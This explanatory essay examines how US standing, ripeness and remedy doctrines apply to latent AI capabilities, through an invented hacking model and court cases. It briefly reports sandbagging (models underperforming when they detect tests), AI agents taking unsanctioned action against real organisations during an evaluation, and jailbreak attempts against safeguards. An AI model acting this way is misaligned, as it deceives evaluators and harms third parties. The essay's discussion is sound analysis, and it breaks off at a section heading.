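# Speculative harm in law and the governance of unused AI capabilities

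## What an unused AI capability is and where the law asks for harm

Speculative harm, in law, is injury that has not happened and may never happen. U.S. courts, especially federal courts, often refuse to act on it because they expect a person who sues to have already been injured or to face injury soon. AI has produced a new kind of case for this rule. Developers and government laboratories now test models for dangerous abilities, and they sometimes find that a model can do something harmful that nobody has yet used it to do.

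A *latent capability* is something an AI system can do, or that a person could get it to do with modest effort, but that it has not yet done outside testing. Such a capability may matter a great deal to public safety, although by definition it has not yet hurt anyone.

### Capability, propensity, risk and harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model that fails at a task in a bare chat window may succeed at it when given software tools and a day to work.

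A *propensity* is what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group when it does so. The system could produce the best allocation, and its bias keeps it from doing so. They also express the difference mathematically. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

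P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half, and more ability never lowers it. But a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the certain $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and only a system between them chooses the $30 option. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a range of propensity where success is likely.

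In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The experiments measured mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result supports the distinction between capability and propensity more than any forecast of dangerous conduct. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI also suggests considering propensities.

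*Risk* is a further step away from the test result. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The probability depends on the model and also on who has access to it, what those people want, how well the safeguards hold and how well the likely targets defend themselves. *Harm* is the injury itself, such as stolen records or a hospital emergency department closed for a week.

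An invented example, Model M, shows the difference between these terms. With its safeguards off, Model M breaks into a simulated company network in 9 of 10 test runs. It has never broken into a network outside a test.

The nine successes measure Model M's capability, and no harm has occurred so far. They do not measure its propensity, which is how often it would attack a network unprompted, or the risk, which includes the chance that a criminal will use it against a particular firm next year.

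Real models have done this and more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks known as cyber ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. Earlier in 2026, AISI also noted that its ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company. A perfect score on a range is strong evidence of skill, but it does not show how likely any given company is to suffer a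 break-in.

A capability can be used "outside a test" even during an evaluation. In 2026 AISI disclosed that its AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A capability used in this way is no longer latent, whatever the testers intended. Model M's capability is still latent because the model has acted only inside its simulation.

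### Four kinds of latent capability

A capability is **known but never exercised** when testers have seen it in the model but nobody has used it outside testing. Model M's hacking skill is an example. A plaintiff or regulator can cite the test record, and the dispute is about what the record implies. Developers sometimes treat a capability as known before they are certain of it. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards in response.

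A model may have a capability that its testers missed. One common reason is that they stopped the test too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. With a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

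A model may also perform below its ability during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. Nobody can plead, regulate or insure against a specific ability that nobody knows about, but a rule can still require developers to look for such abilities.

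**Some capabilities are blocked by safeguards.** The model has the ability, but refusal training, filters, monitoring or access limits keep people from using it. The block can be partial. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but roughly one attempt in twelve still did not end in a refusal. In a lawsuit, the developer would stress the 91.5%, while the plaintiff would stress the remainder and add that safeguards can be removed entirely if someone steals the model or the developer changes its policy.

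**Some capabilities are reachable only after further training or added tools.** The model cannot do the task as it stands, but someone could make it able to by training it further on new data (fine-tuning) or by adding scaffolding, which is software built around a model to help it with a task, such as a program that lets it run code and read the results. The worry is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and alter. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective, though not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. How much work counts as "modest effort" is a judgement, and without a limit the category would cover almost everything, since with enough money and time someone could train almost any model to do almost anything.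 In court, harm from this kind of unused capability would also depend the most on a stranger's future choices.

A capability can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, if the developer of Model M releases it with good safeguards, the model's hacking skill is both known and blocked.

### Courts, parties and remedies

The United States has federal courts and state courts. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* explains that Article III of the Constitution creates the federal judicial power, while each state's constitution and laws establish its own courts. State courts hear most contract disputes and most torts, which are civil wrongs, such as careless injury, for which the victim can sue. They also make the final decision on what state law means. According to the Judicial Learning Center, state courts hear about 90% of all American cases.

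Federal courts hear a narrower range of cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *What types of cases are heard in the federal district courts?* lists among them cases under federal law, cases that involve the federal government, and disputes between citizens or businesses of different states when enough money is at stake. Under that last category, a state-law claim against an AI company in another state may well end up before a federal judge.

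A *private plaintiff* is a person, company or association that sues on its own behalf. A *public enforcer* is an attorney general or agency that sues or issues orders on the public's behalf. Either needs a *cause of action*, a legal rule that entitles that party to a remedy if it proves certain facts. In a negligence case, for example, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage.

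The remedy is usually money (*damages*) or an *injunction*, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Many cases never reach a remedy because the defendant first files a *motion to dismiss*, a request that the judge end the case at the outset. The defendant argues that, even if everything in the complaint is true, the court has no power to hear the case or the law provides no claim. Disputes over speculative harm often end at this stage, before either side has presented evidence about what the technology can do.

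### Where harm enters a lawsuit

Suppose a hospital's network resembles the simulated one, and nobody has attacked the hospital. It sues the developer of Model M and asks a federal court to keep the model off the market.

The judge will first consider whether the hospital may sue. Under Article III, the hospital needs *standing*, which requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A future injury can count if it is close and likely enough, though the Supreme Court has used more than one formula for how likely it must be. The harm the hospital fears will happen only if a criminal gets hold of Model M, defeats its safeguards, chooses this hospital and succeeds. The nine successes in ten runs are evidence mainly about the last of these steps.

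Under the doctrine of *ripeness*, a court can decline to decide a dispute that is premature, for example because the developer has not settled whether to release Model M or with what safeguards.

The hospital also needs a cause of action. Even if it has standing and its dispute is ripe, a negligence claim fails without damage, and the hospital has none to show. Some other legal rules apply only when someone has used a device in a forbidden way, and others apply because of what the device can do. Under a rule of the second kind, Model M's test record could be the central evidence.

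Harm matters last when the court decides what remedy to order. Damages compensate for a loss, so they are of little use to a plaintiff who has lost nothing. An injunction can prevent future harm, but a judge will normally want proof that serious harm is likely without it, and a ban on an entire product is a sweeping order to request.

The hospital must overcome each of these obstacles separately. A critic who objects that "the law" ignores dangerous capabilities may have only one of them in mind. The obstacles also vary with the plaintiff and the court. When the federal government sues to enforce a federal statute, it does not need an injury like the hospital's, and whether it has to prove harm at all depends on how Congress wrote the statute.

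Whether a suit can proceed can depend on which court hears it, as the Supreme Court case *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) shows. Arizona taxpayers and an association of about 20,000 teachers sued in state court over a statute that let the state lease school lands for mining without advertising them or charging their full appraised value. They argued that the statute had cost the school trust funds millions of dollars. Four of the eight justices who took part concluded that a federal trial court would have thrown the suit out. They reasoned that if the leases brought in more money, the legislature might cut its other spending on schools, so any benefit to these taxpayers was "pure speculation". The other four saw no need to decide the point.

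The Arizona Supreme Court had nevertheless ruled for the plaintiffs, and the US Supreme Court affirmed, observing that Article III does not bind state courts. It could review the case because the mining companies' loss in Arizona had given them a concrete injury of their own. The case establishes that a plaintiff who lacks Article III standing can sometimes win in state court, but it is about leases and taxes and does not establish that a state judge would restrain an AI developer. States also have their own standing rules, some of them close to the federal ones.

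### Rules made before anyone sues

A legislature can write a rule without a plaintiff, an injury or a ripe dispute. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence whether or not the driver hits anyone, and lawmakers did not have to name a future victim to make it one. Similarly, a legislature could rely on nine simulated break-ins to require the developer of Model M to report its test results or keep certain safeguards in place.

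The legal thresholds differ because they serve different purposes. Justia's *Substantial Interest*, a commentary on the constitutional law of standing, traces the modern doctrine to the separation of powers and to concern about the properly limited role of courts in a democracy. Judges decide disputes between parties, while elected bodies are responsible for making predictions on the public's behalf.

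Legislatures face other limits. Congress can act only under a power the Constitution grants it, and a statute must respect individual rights. If a statute burdens speech, a court reviewing it may demand evidence that the danger is real. Not having to show harm before acting also makes it easier to legislate badly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

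The complaint that law cannot deal with speculative harm could mean that no legal institution can attach a binding consequence, such as a duty, an order or a penalty, to an AI capability that has hurt nobody. It could also mean only that some actors in some courts, chiefly private plaintiffs in federal court, cannot do so. If the broad claim is true, the legal system itself has a gap, and closing it might take constitutional change. If only the narrow claim is true, the outcome depends on who has the power to act, in which forum, and whether a legislature has given them a rule to enforce.

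## Standing: when a risk of future injury is enough to sue

The hospital that wants Model M off the market must first show a federal judge that it has standing. Federal courts still apply the test of injury, causation and remedy as Justice Scalia set it out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). First, the plaintiff must have an "injury in fact" that is personal, concrete and "actual or imminent." Second, the injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent choice of someone outside the case. Third, a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy the injury, so a merely speculative benefit is not enough.

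The plaintiff must offer more proof of standing as the case goes on. At the start, general allegations may be enough. If the defendant asks for judgment without a trial, the plaintiff must support standing with specific facts in sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, the plaintiff must prove any of those facts that the defendant disputes.

In *Lujan*, wildlife groups challenged a rule that let US agencies fund projects abroad without consulting about endangered species. Two members swore that they had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to go back. When a lawyer asked one of them for a date, she said that Sri Lanka was in a civil war and that she did not know. The Court held that "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent. Justice Kennedy agreed but conceded that requiring airline tickets or a date might seem trivial.

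The hospital has no such problem, because it will stay where it is. But it has to show that an attack is imminent and that the injury would be attributable to the developer, even though a criminal would carry out the attack.

### A chain of guesses

The Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the main obstacle for anyone who fears what a stranger might do. A 2008 statute let the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause against each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day it became law, because they regularly spoke with people whom they thought the government would want to hear. By five votes to four, the Court held that they lacked standing. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five further events:

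1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts. The plaintiffs knew nothing of its actual targeting practices, and the statute permitted surveillance without requiring any.
2. It would use this statute to do so. It could also use older surveillance powers or get the information from a foreign intelligence service. If it did, the plaintiffs could not trace their injury to the law they were challenging.
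3. The judges of a special surveillance court would approve the government's procedures. The majority was reluctant to guess how independent decision-makers would use their judgment.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those it picked up.

The majority put no numbers on these steps, but a chain like this tends to fail because the probabilities multiply. If each of the five events is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each event would have to be about 87% likely for that chance to reach 50%. A judge can therefore think each step is probable and still conclude that the injury probably won't happen.

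Justice Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court's four dissenters, thought the links were much stronger. Under the older law, one plaintiff's client had already had some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails intercepted. In 2011 the surveillance court received 1,676 applications and approved all but two, which the government had withdrawn. Breyer also asked how likely the government was to intercept *at least some* of the plaintiffs' conversations. That is easier to show because, even if the number of links makes any one interception unlikely, each additional conversation gives the government another opportunity. If each of 20 conversations had an independent 10% chance of interception, the chance of at least one interception would be 88%.

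Breyer counted the government's technical capacity as evidence that it would act. This is the closest either opinion comes to treating a capability as proof of future harm, but he also relied on the content of the conversations, the strong motives on both sides and the government's past behaviour. The hospital has good evidence of what Model M can do, but it cannot point to a particular attacker with a motive and a record.

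The plaintiffs also argued that the risk was already costing them money, for example because they had to travel to meet people they would otherwise have telephoned. The majority answered that plaintiffs cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. Otherwise, as a lower-court judge had put it, anyone could weaken the standing requirement for the price of a plane ticket. On this reasoning, a hospital that bought new network defences because of Model M could not use that expense to establish standing unless it first proved that the threat was real enough.

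### When a "substantial risk" suffices

In footnote 5 of *Clapper*, the majority acknowledged that plaintiffs need not always show that harm is literally certain, and that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. The majority doubted whether this was a different standard and held that the plaintiffs would fail it anyway. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court included the looser test in the main text of its opinion, saying that a future injury may suffice if it is certainly impending *or* if there is a substantial risk of it.

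The plaintiff in *Driehaus* was an anti-abortion group that wanted to criticise politicians in Ohio, where a state law could make knowingly false statements about a candidate a crime. A congressman had already brought a complaint against the group under that law, and the group planned to make similar statements again. It knew from experience who might act against it and under which law.

The farmers in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) grew conventional alfalfa and feared that their crops would pick up genes from an engineered variety that the government had deregulated. As the Supreme Court later recounted in *Clapper*, growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas. The farms also lay well within the range of the bees that pollinate alfalfa, which is at least two to ten miles. The risk therefore depended very little on anyone's future choices.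 The farmers' spending also counted toward standing, because they would have to test their crops even if no contamination ever occurred. Breyer saw little difference between those tests and the *Clapper* plaintiffs' travel, but the majority thought the difference was large because the farmers had concrete evidence of the danger.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) looks like the most promising precedent for someone worried about a catastrophe. The state challenged the refusal of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five justices held that the state had standing because rising seas threatened its coast. They held that the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, was real, and that it was enough that regulation would reduce the risk to some extent.

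A private plaintiff could not rely on all of this reasoning. The majority gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state and Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's decision. Rising seas had also begun to submerge the state's land.

### Two to four victims

The Supreme Court has never said what percentage makes a risk substantial. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, came close in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which is linked to skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that EPA had allowed too much new production of the pesticide.

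Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, compared two estimates of the lifetime risk that the rule would give a person nonfatal skin cancer. An industry expert put it at about 1 in 200,000, and EPA's expert at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had about 490,000 members, so the expected number of victims among them was:

490,000 × 1/200,000 ≈ 2.5

490,000 × 1/129,000 ≈ 3.8

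The court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. Each member's risk was tiny, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such cancer is between about 91% and 98%.

Less than six months earlier, the same three judges had dismissed the case in an opinion the court later withdrew. In it, Randolph divided an estimate of ten extra deaths across 293 million Americans and 145 years, which gave each person an annual risk of 1 in 4.2 billion. The industry expert added that even if NRDC's members otherwise lived forever, it would take about 12,000 years on average for the first of them to die from the added risk.

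The withdrawn opinion also put the risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million "over the next 145 years". That period appears to be a mistake, because dividing 2,000 cases by 293 million people and 145 years gives 1 in 21 million per *year*. Over a hundred-year life, that is roughly 1 in 210,000, almost the same as the lifetime risk that the court accepted in August. The danger had hardly changed between the two opinions, but the judges had switched from deaths to cancers and from annual to lifetime risk after EPA's own expert told them that an annual figure was not practical.

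NRDC went on to lose on the merits, and the court expressly left open whether a quantitative approach was correct. Later rulings have made the method harder to use. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit began to require both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from an organisation's size that some member would probably be harmed. It required the organisation to identify a particular member who would be, which nobody can do for future cancer cases. Breyer's dissent in *Clapper* nevertheless cited the NRDC case with approval, and the majority did not reject it.

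Suppose an association of 5,000 hospitals sues over Model M and calculates the risk to its members the way NRDC did. It estimates a 50% chance that criminals will obtain the model without its safeguards this year. It also estimates that, if they do, they will attack ten hospitals and succeed 90% of the time. The expected number of victims is 0.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5, more than NRDC had.

These risks are not independent, however. In half of all cases the criminals never get the model and no hospital suffers, so the chance of even one victim is only about 50%. The association's figures are also much weaker than those in the NRDC case, where both sides relied on the same quantitative model, built by EPA's expert. The test record supports the association's nine-in-ten figure, at least for networks like the simulated one, but the 50% and the ten attacks are guesses.

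### Risk supports injunctions better than damages

The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) added a distinction based on the remedy the plaintiff seeks. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that warned them if a customer might be on a Treasury list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of people who weren't on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealership refused to sell him a car.

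Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its internal files. A jury awarded every member of the class more than $7,300, a total of over $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over the accuracy of their files. Their injury was close to defamation because the false statement had reached someone outside the company.

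The unsent alerts resemble a latent capability, since they could have done damage at any time but, as far as the evidence showed, had done none. The 6,332 class members argued that the risk of disclosure was itself an injury. The Court said that a plaintiff may seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but that for damages, risk alone is not a concrete harm unless exposure to it causes some separate injury. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) recounts the Court's example of a motorist who drives a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and has no claim for damages if no crash follows.

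These plaintiffs lost for reasons other than the size of the risk. TransUnion had sent out reports on 23% of the class in seven months, a far higher rate than any in the methyl bromide case. Under *TransUnion*, the hospital therefore cannot collect damages for its past exposure to the threat of Model M, however serious that threat was. It has a better chance of getting an injunction, but it would still have to meet the standard in *Clapper*.

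In the student article *How Close Is Close Enough*, Hua (2026) examined what happened to privacy suits after *TransUnion*. Hua searched a legal database for federal rulings from 2018 to 2024 on whether someone suing under a privacy statute had a concrete injury. She narrowed the 824 opinions and orders she found to 579, read each one and recorded the result, counting a partial success as a success. Courts found a concrete injury in 63.4% of the 224 rulings before *TransUnion* and in 56.9% of the 355 after it. The yearly rate fell to 47% in 2022 and returned to 63% by 2024.

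The overall drop is weak evidence that the decision closed the courts to privacy plaintiffs. Hua reports no significance test, and a standard comparison of her two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the gap. The change also varied by circuit. The success rate rose from 58% to 72% in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and fell from 73% to 42% in the Fourth, which covers Virginia and its neighbours. The mix of cases changed as well. Suits under a debt-collection statute increased from 32 to 98, and their success rate fell from 72% to 24%. The success rate for all other cases rose from about 62% to 69%.

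Those debt-collection suits are the part of the study most relevant to unused capabilities. Hua explains that courts stopped accepting a risk of disclosure as enough for standing when the plaintiff did not allege that a third party had seen the information. After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs who likened their injury to public disclosure succeeded in 1 of 42 rulings.

### Hackable cars and forgetful chatbots

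Courts have considered products with a dangerous capability that nobody had used outside a demonstration. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners in California sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors in 2015, alleging that hackers could reach the cars' internal computers and take over functions such as steering and braking. A federal judge dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2017. The owners could not point to any car that had been hacked outside a controlled setting. They also argued that they had overpaid for insecure cars, but they offered no facts, such as falling resale prices, to show that the security flaws had lowered the cars' market value.

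In July 2015, two security researchers went further than the *Cahen* plaintiffs could by remotely taking control of a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, although no criminal had used the flaw and nobody had been hurt. Federal vehicle-safety law covers unreasonable *risks* of accidents, so the regulator could get involved before anyone was injured.

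Owners of the affected vehicles sued in *Flynn v. FCA*. They could not recover for the danger of a future hack, so their case came to depend on the claim that they had overpaid. The case lasted for years, until the defendants challenged the facts behind that claim and the owners failed to support it with evidence. The appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal in 2022. A single demonstration had been enough to prompt a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, but it did not give their owners standing to sue over the danger. By then, the free repair had also removed much of their grounds for complaint.

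The closest AI cases concern copyright and a model's ability to repeat its training data. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for removing authors' names and copyright notices from articles that it used to train ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed *Raw Story v. OpenAI* in November 2024. The sites lacked standing to seek damages, as did the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, because they did not show that ChatGPT had reproduced any of their articles for a user. To seek an injunction, they had to show a substantial risk that it would. McMahon thought the risk was remote because ChatGPT draws on so much text. The sites had cited statistics on copying by an earlier version, but these did not establish how the current version behaved.

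Other judges have been more receptive. In February 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, allowed a similar claim by *The Intercept* to proceed. He compared the removal of copyright information to interference with property, which can be an injury even if nobody publishes the result. On that view, the harm is complete at the time of training, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show a risk of future injury.

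In 2023, a California judge had taken a third route in *Doe v. GitHub*. Programmers complained that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, could reproduce their code without its licence terms. At first they could not show that it had done this with their own work, so they had no standing for damages. But GitHub's own research had found that about 1% of suggestions contained a long snippet matching the training data. Because so many people used the tool, the judge found a substantial risk of copying and let the programmers seek an injunction. It helped that they had a measured rate for the product at issue, which Raw Story lacked.

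Test results showing how often a model does something in ordinary use therefore help a plaintiff more than results showing only that it can. The *GitHub* programmers also had fewer causal steps to prove, because Copilot would produce the infringing text itself in response to ordinary requests, whereas Model M will hurt the hospital only if a criminal decides to use it against the hospital.

### Arguments for and against the doctrine

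The case for strict standing rules starts with the separation of powers. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court imagined a factory in Maine that breaks a federal pollution law. A neighbour whose land is polluted can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if a statute offers her damages, because she is unharmed and would be suing only to make the factory comply with the law. If anyone could sue over any violation, private plaintiffs and their lawyers would decide how vigorously to enforce federal law. The Court thought that choice belonged to the executive branch, which answers to voters.

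That argument has some force for AI. An order against Model M would affect everyone who uses it for ordinary work, but those users would not be parties to the case. The hospital has no duty to weigh their interests against its own.

Critics often object that a strict standing rule may leave nobody able to sue. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court replied that this is not a reason to find standing and pointed to other ways judges could review the surveillance. That reply is less reassuring when no other body has the power to act.

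Other objections concern consistency. Breyer asked whether a court would turn away homeowners threatened by an unlawful dam because the risk of a flood was 60% rather than 90%. Courts routinely issue injunctions against probable harms. Amanda Leiter, who had worked on NRDC's brief in the methyl bromide case, warned in *Substance or Illusion?* (2009) against making standing depend on a minimum size of risk. In the two NRDC opinions, the same facts met the threshold once and failed it once, depending on how the judges expressed the risk. Curtis Bradley and Ernest Young, in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (2024), find no good constitutional reason to exclude probabilistic injuries as a class.

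A test based on probability alone also ignores severity, so it treats a 1% chance of a stolen password the same as a 1% chance of a closed emergency department. In *Standing Uncertainty* (2015), Andrew Sand proposed that courts multiply the probability of a feared harm by its size. Randolph had already noted in the withdrawn NRDC opinion that the impact of an event might affect the assessment. But he also saw why courts want some minimum, because if any increase in risk counts, a person whose chance of harm goes from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion can sue.

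The critics are right that the case law is inconsistent, and a more generous rule would have helped the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. It would help the hospital less, because the hospital would still need a credible estimate of how likely an attack is. Without one, its expected loss would be a guess, however large the potential loss.

### Fear as damage in Europe

European data-protection law makes it easier to get compensation over harm that has not happened. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress. After hackers attacked Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people, one of those people sued because she feared that someone would misuse hers. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage, provided that the national judge finds the fear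 well founded.

The requirement that fear be well founded excludes some claims. In January 2024 the same court considered a case in which staff at a German electronics shop had given one customer's paperwork to another. The shop got the documents back within about half an hour, and nobody had read them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not entitle anyone to compensation.

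English law has moved the same way. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator posted police officers' annual statements to out-of-date addresses. Most of the officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. The Court of Appeal held that they could still claim for fear of misuse if the fear was objectively well founded, and that their claims did not have to meet any minimum level of seriousness.

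The 6,332 people in *TransUnion* might have done better under these rules, but only those who knew about the alerts, because people cannot fear a risk they don't know about. The US Supreme Court left open whether distress at a known risk could be the "separate" harm that supports damages. The European claims cover only fear that results from a breach of data-protection law, so someone must already have mishandled the claimant's personal data. This matters for Model M because a hospital that only fears what a model could do has no claim under the GDPR.

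## Ripeness and injunctions against harm that has not happened

Even if the hospital shows that Model M puts it at substantial risk, a federal judge may find that the dispute is not yet *ripe*, meaning developed enough for a court to decide. Ripeness depends on when the plaintiff sues. It often overlaps with standing, which concerns what the plaintiff stands to lose, because an injury that depends on many undecided things is both less certain and harder to judge. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority traced both requirements to Article III and described an unripe case as one that rests on "contingent future events" that may never happen.

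Justice Harlan (1967), in *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner*, set out the usual test for ripeness. Congress had required drug labels to print a medicine's generic name prominently, and the Commissioner of Food and Drugs read this to require the generic name every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers sued before the government had enforced the rule against anyone. Harlan considered whether the issues were fit for a court to decide and how much hardship the parties would suffer if they had to wait. The Court let the manufacturers sue. The issues were fit because the rule was final and the only question was what Congress had meant. The hardship was plain because the companies had to either destroy their printed stock and pay for new labels, or carry on as before and risk prosecution.

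People who fear the effects of a decision aimed at somebody else have more trouble meeting this test. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998), the Sierra Club had challenged a plan for a national forest in Ohio. The plan identified 126,000 acres as suitable for timber and projected logging on about 8,000 of them over ten years, but it did not authorise any logging. Before any trees could be cut, the Forest Service had to choose a site, study the environmental effects, hear objections and make a further decision, which the Sierra Club could challenge in court. The justices saw little hardship in waiting. They also thought that an early ruling might interfere with the agency's own revisions, and that judges would have better facts in a dispute about a particular site.

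In *Trump v. New York*, the Supreme Court applied this reasoning even though officials had announced what they wanted to do. In July 2020 President Trump adopted a policy of leaving immigrants without lawful status out of the population figures that determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives. The majority found the challenge "riddled with contingencies and speculation". By then everyone agreed that the government could not exclude all of the estimated 10.5 million people, yet the plaintiffs' only evidence about lost seats assumed that it would. Unlike the rule in *Abbott*, the policy did not require the plaintiffs to do anything in the meantime. Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented because the government still intended to exclude as many people as it could and had said that it could already exclude tens of thousands in immigration detention. The policy never took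 effect. Trump left office before the Census Bureau had produced the figures, and President Biden revoked the policy.

Most ripeness cases concern government decisions, but a judge could reason in a similar way about Model M while its developer's release plans are unsettled. But the Sierra Club was sure of another chance to sue before any logging began. The hospital might have no such chance if the developer published the model's weights overnight, because nobody could then recall the copies. Waiting would be a much smaller hardship for the hospital if the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it.

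### When AI companies sue too early or too late

Ripeness can also delay companies that want to challenge a regulation. In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, decided the same day as *Abbott*, the Supreme Court held that cosmetics makers had sued too early over a rule that let officials stop certifying a company's colour additives if it refused to let inspectors in. PastPaperHero's *Toilet Goods Ass'n v. Gardner* explains that the rule did not force the companies to change their everyday conduct, and that any company that lost its certification could challenge that decision afterwards. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to wait for an inspection before it could contest a regulator's power to inspect its laboratory.

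Companies usually do better when a statute requires them to change their products by a certain date, but the timing can still be awkward. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that was due to take effect on June 30. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) recounts that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, and that the court froze enforcement on April 27. The state had agreed to the freeze because its legislature might soon replace the law. HR Dive (2026) reported that the order gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or legislation to file an amended complaint or its request for an injunction. The court could therefore wait to see whether the law would be replaced, without xAI having to comply in the meantime.

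xAI waited longer in Minnesota and fared worse. The state's law targets "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear naked, and allows penalties of $500,000 for each access, download or use. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. Judge Donovan Frank refused, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." Techdirt found this odd, given the size of the penalties. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a judge in the case also concluded that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state.

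Both orders depended partly on timing, though neither was a ruling on ripeness. A company that sues early may find that the law is still changing, but if it waits until just before enforcement, the judge may ask why it didn't sue sooner. Even a well-timed request can fail. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, because xAI had not shown that it would probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

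### Why courts rarely order an agency to regulate

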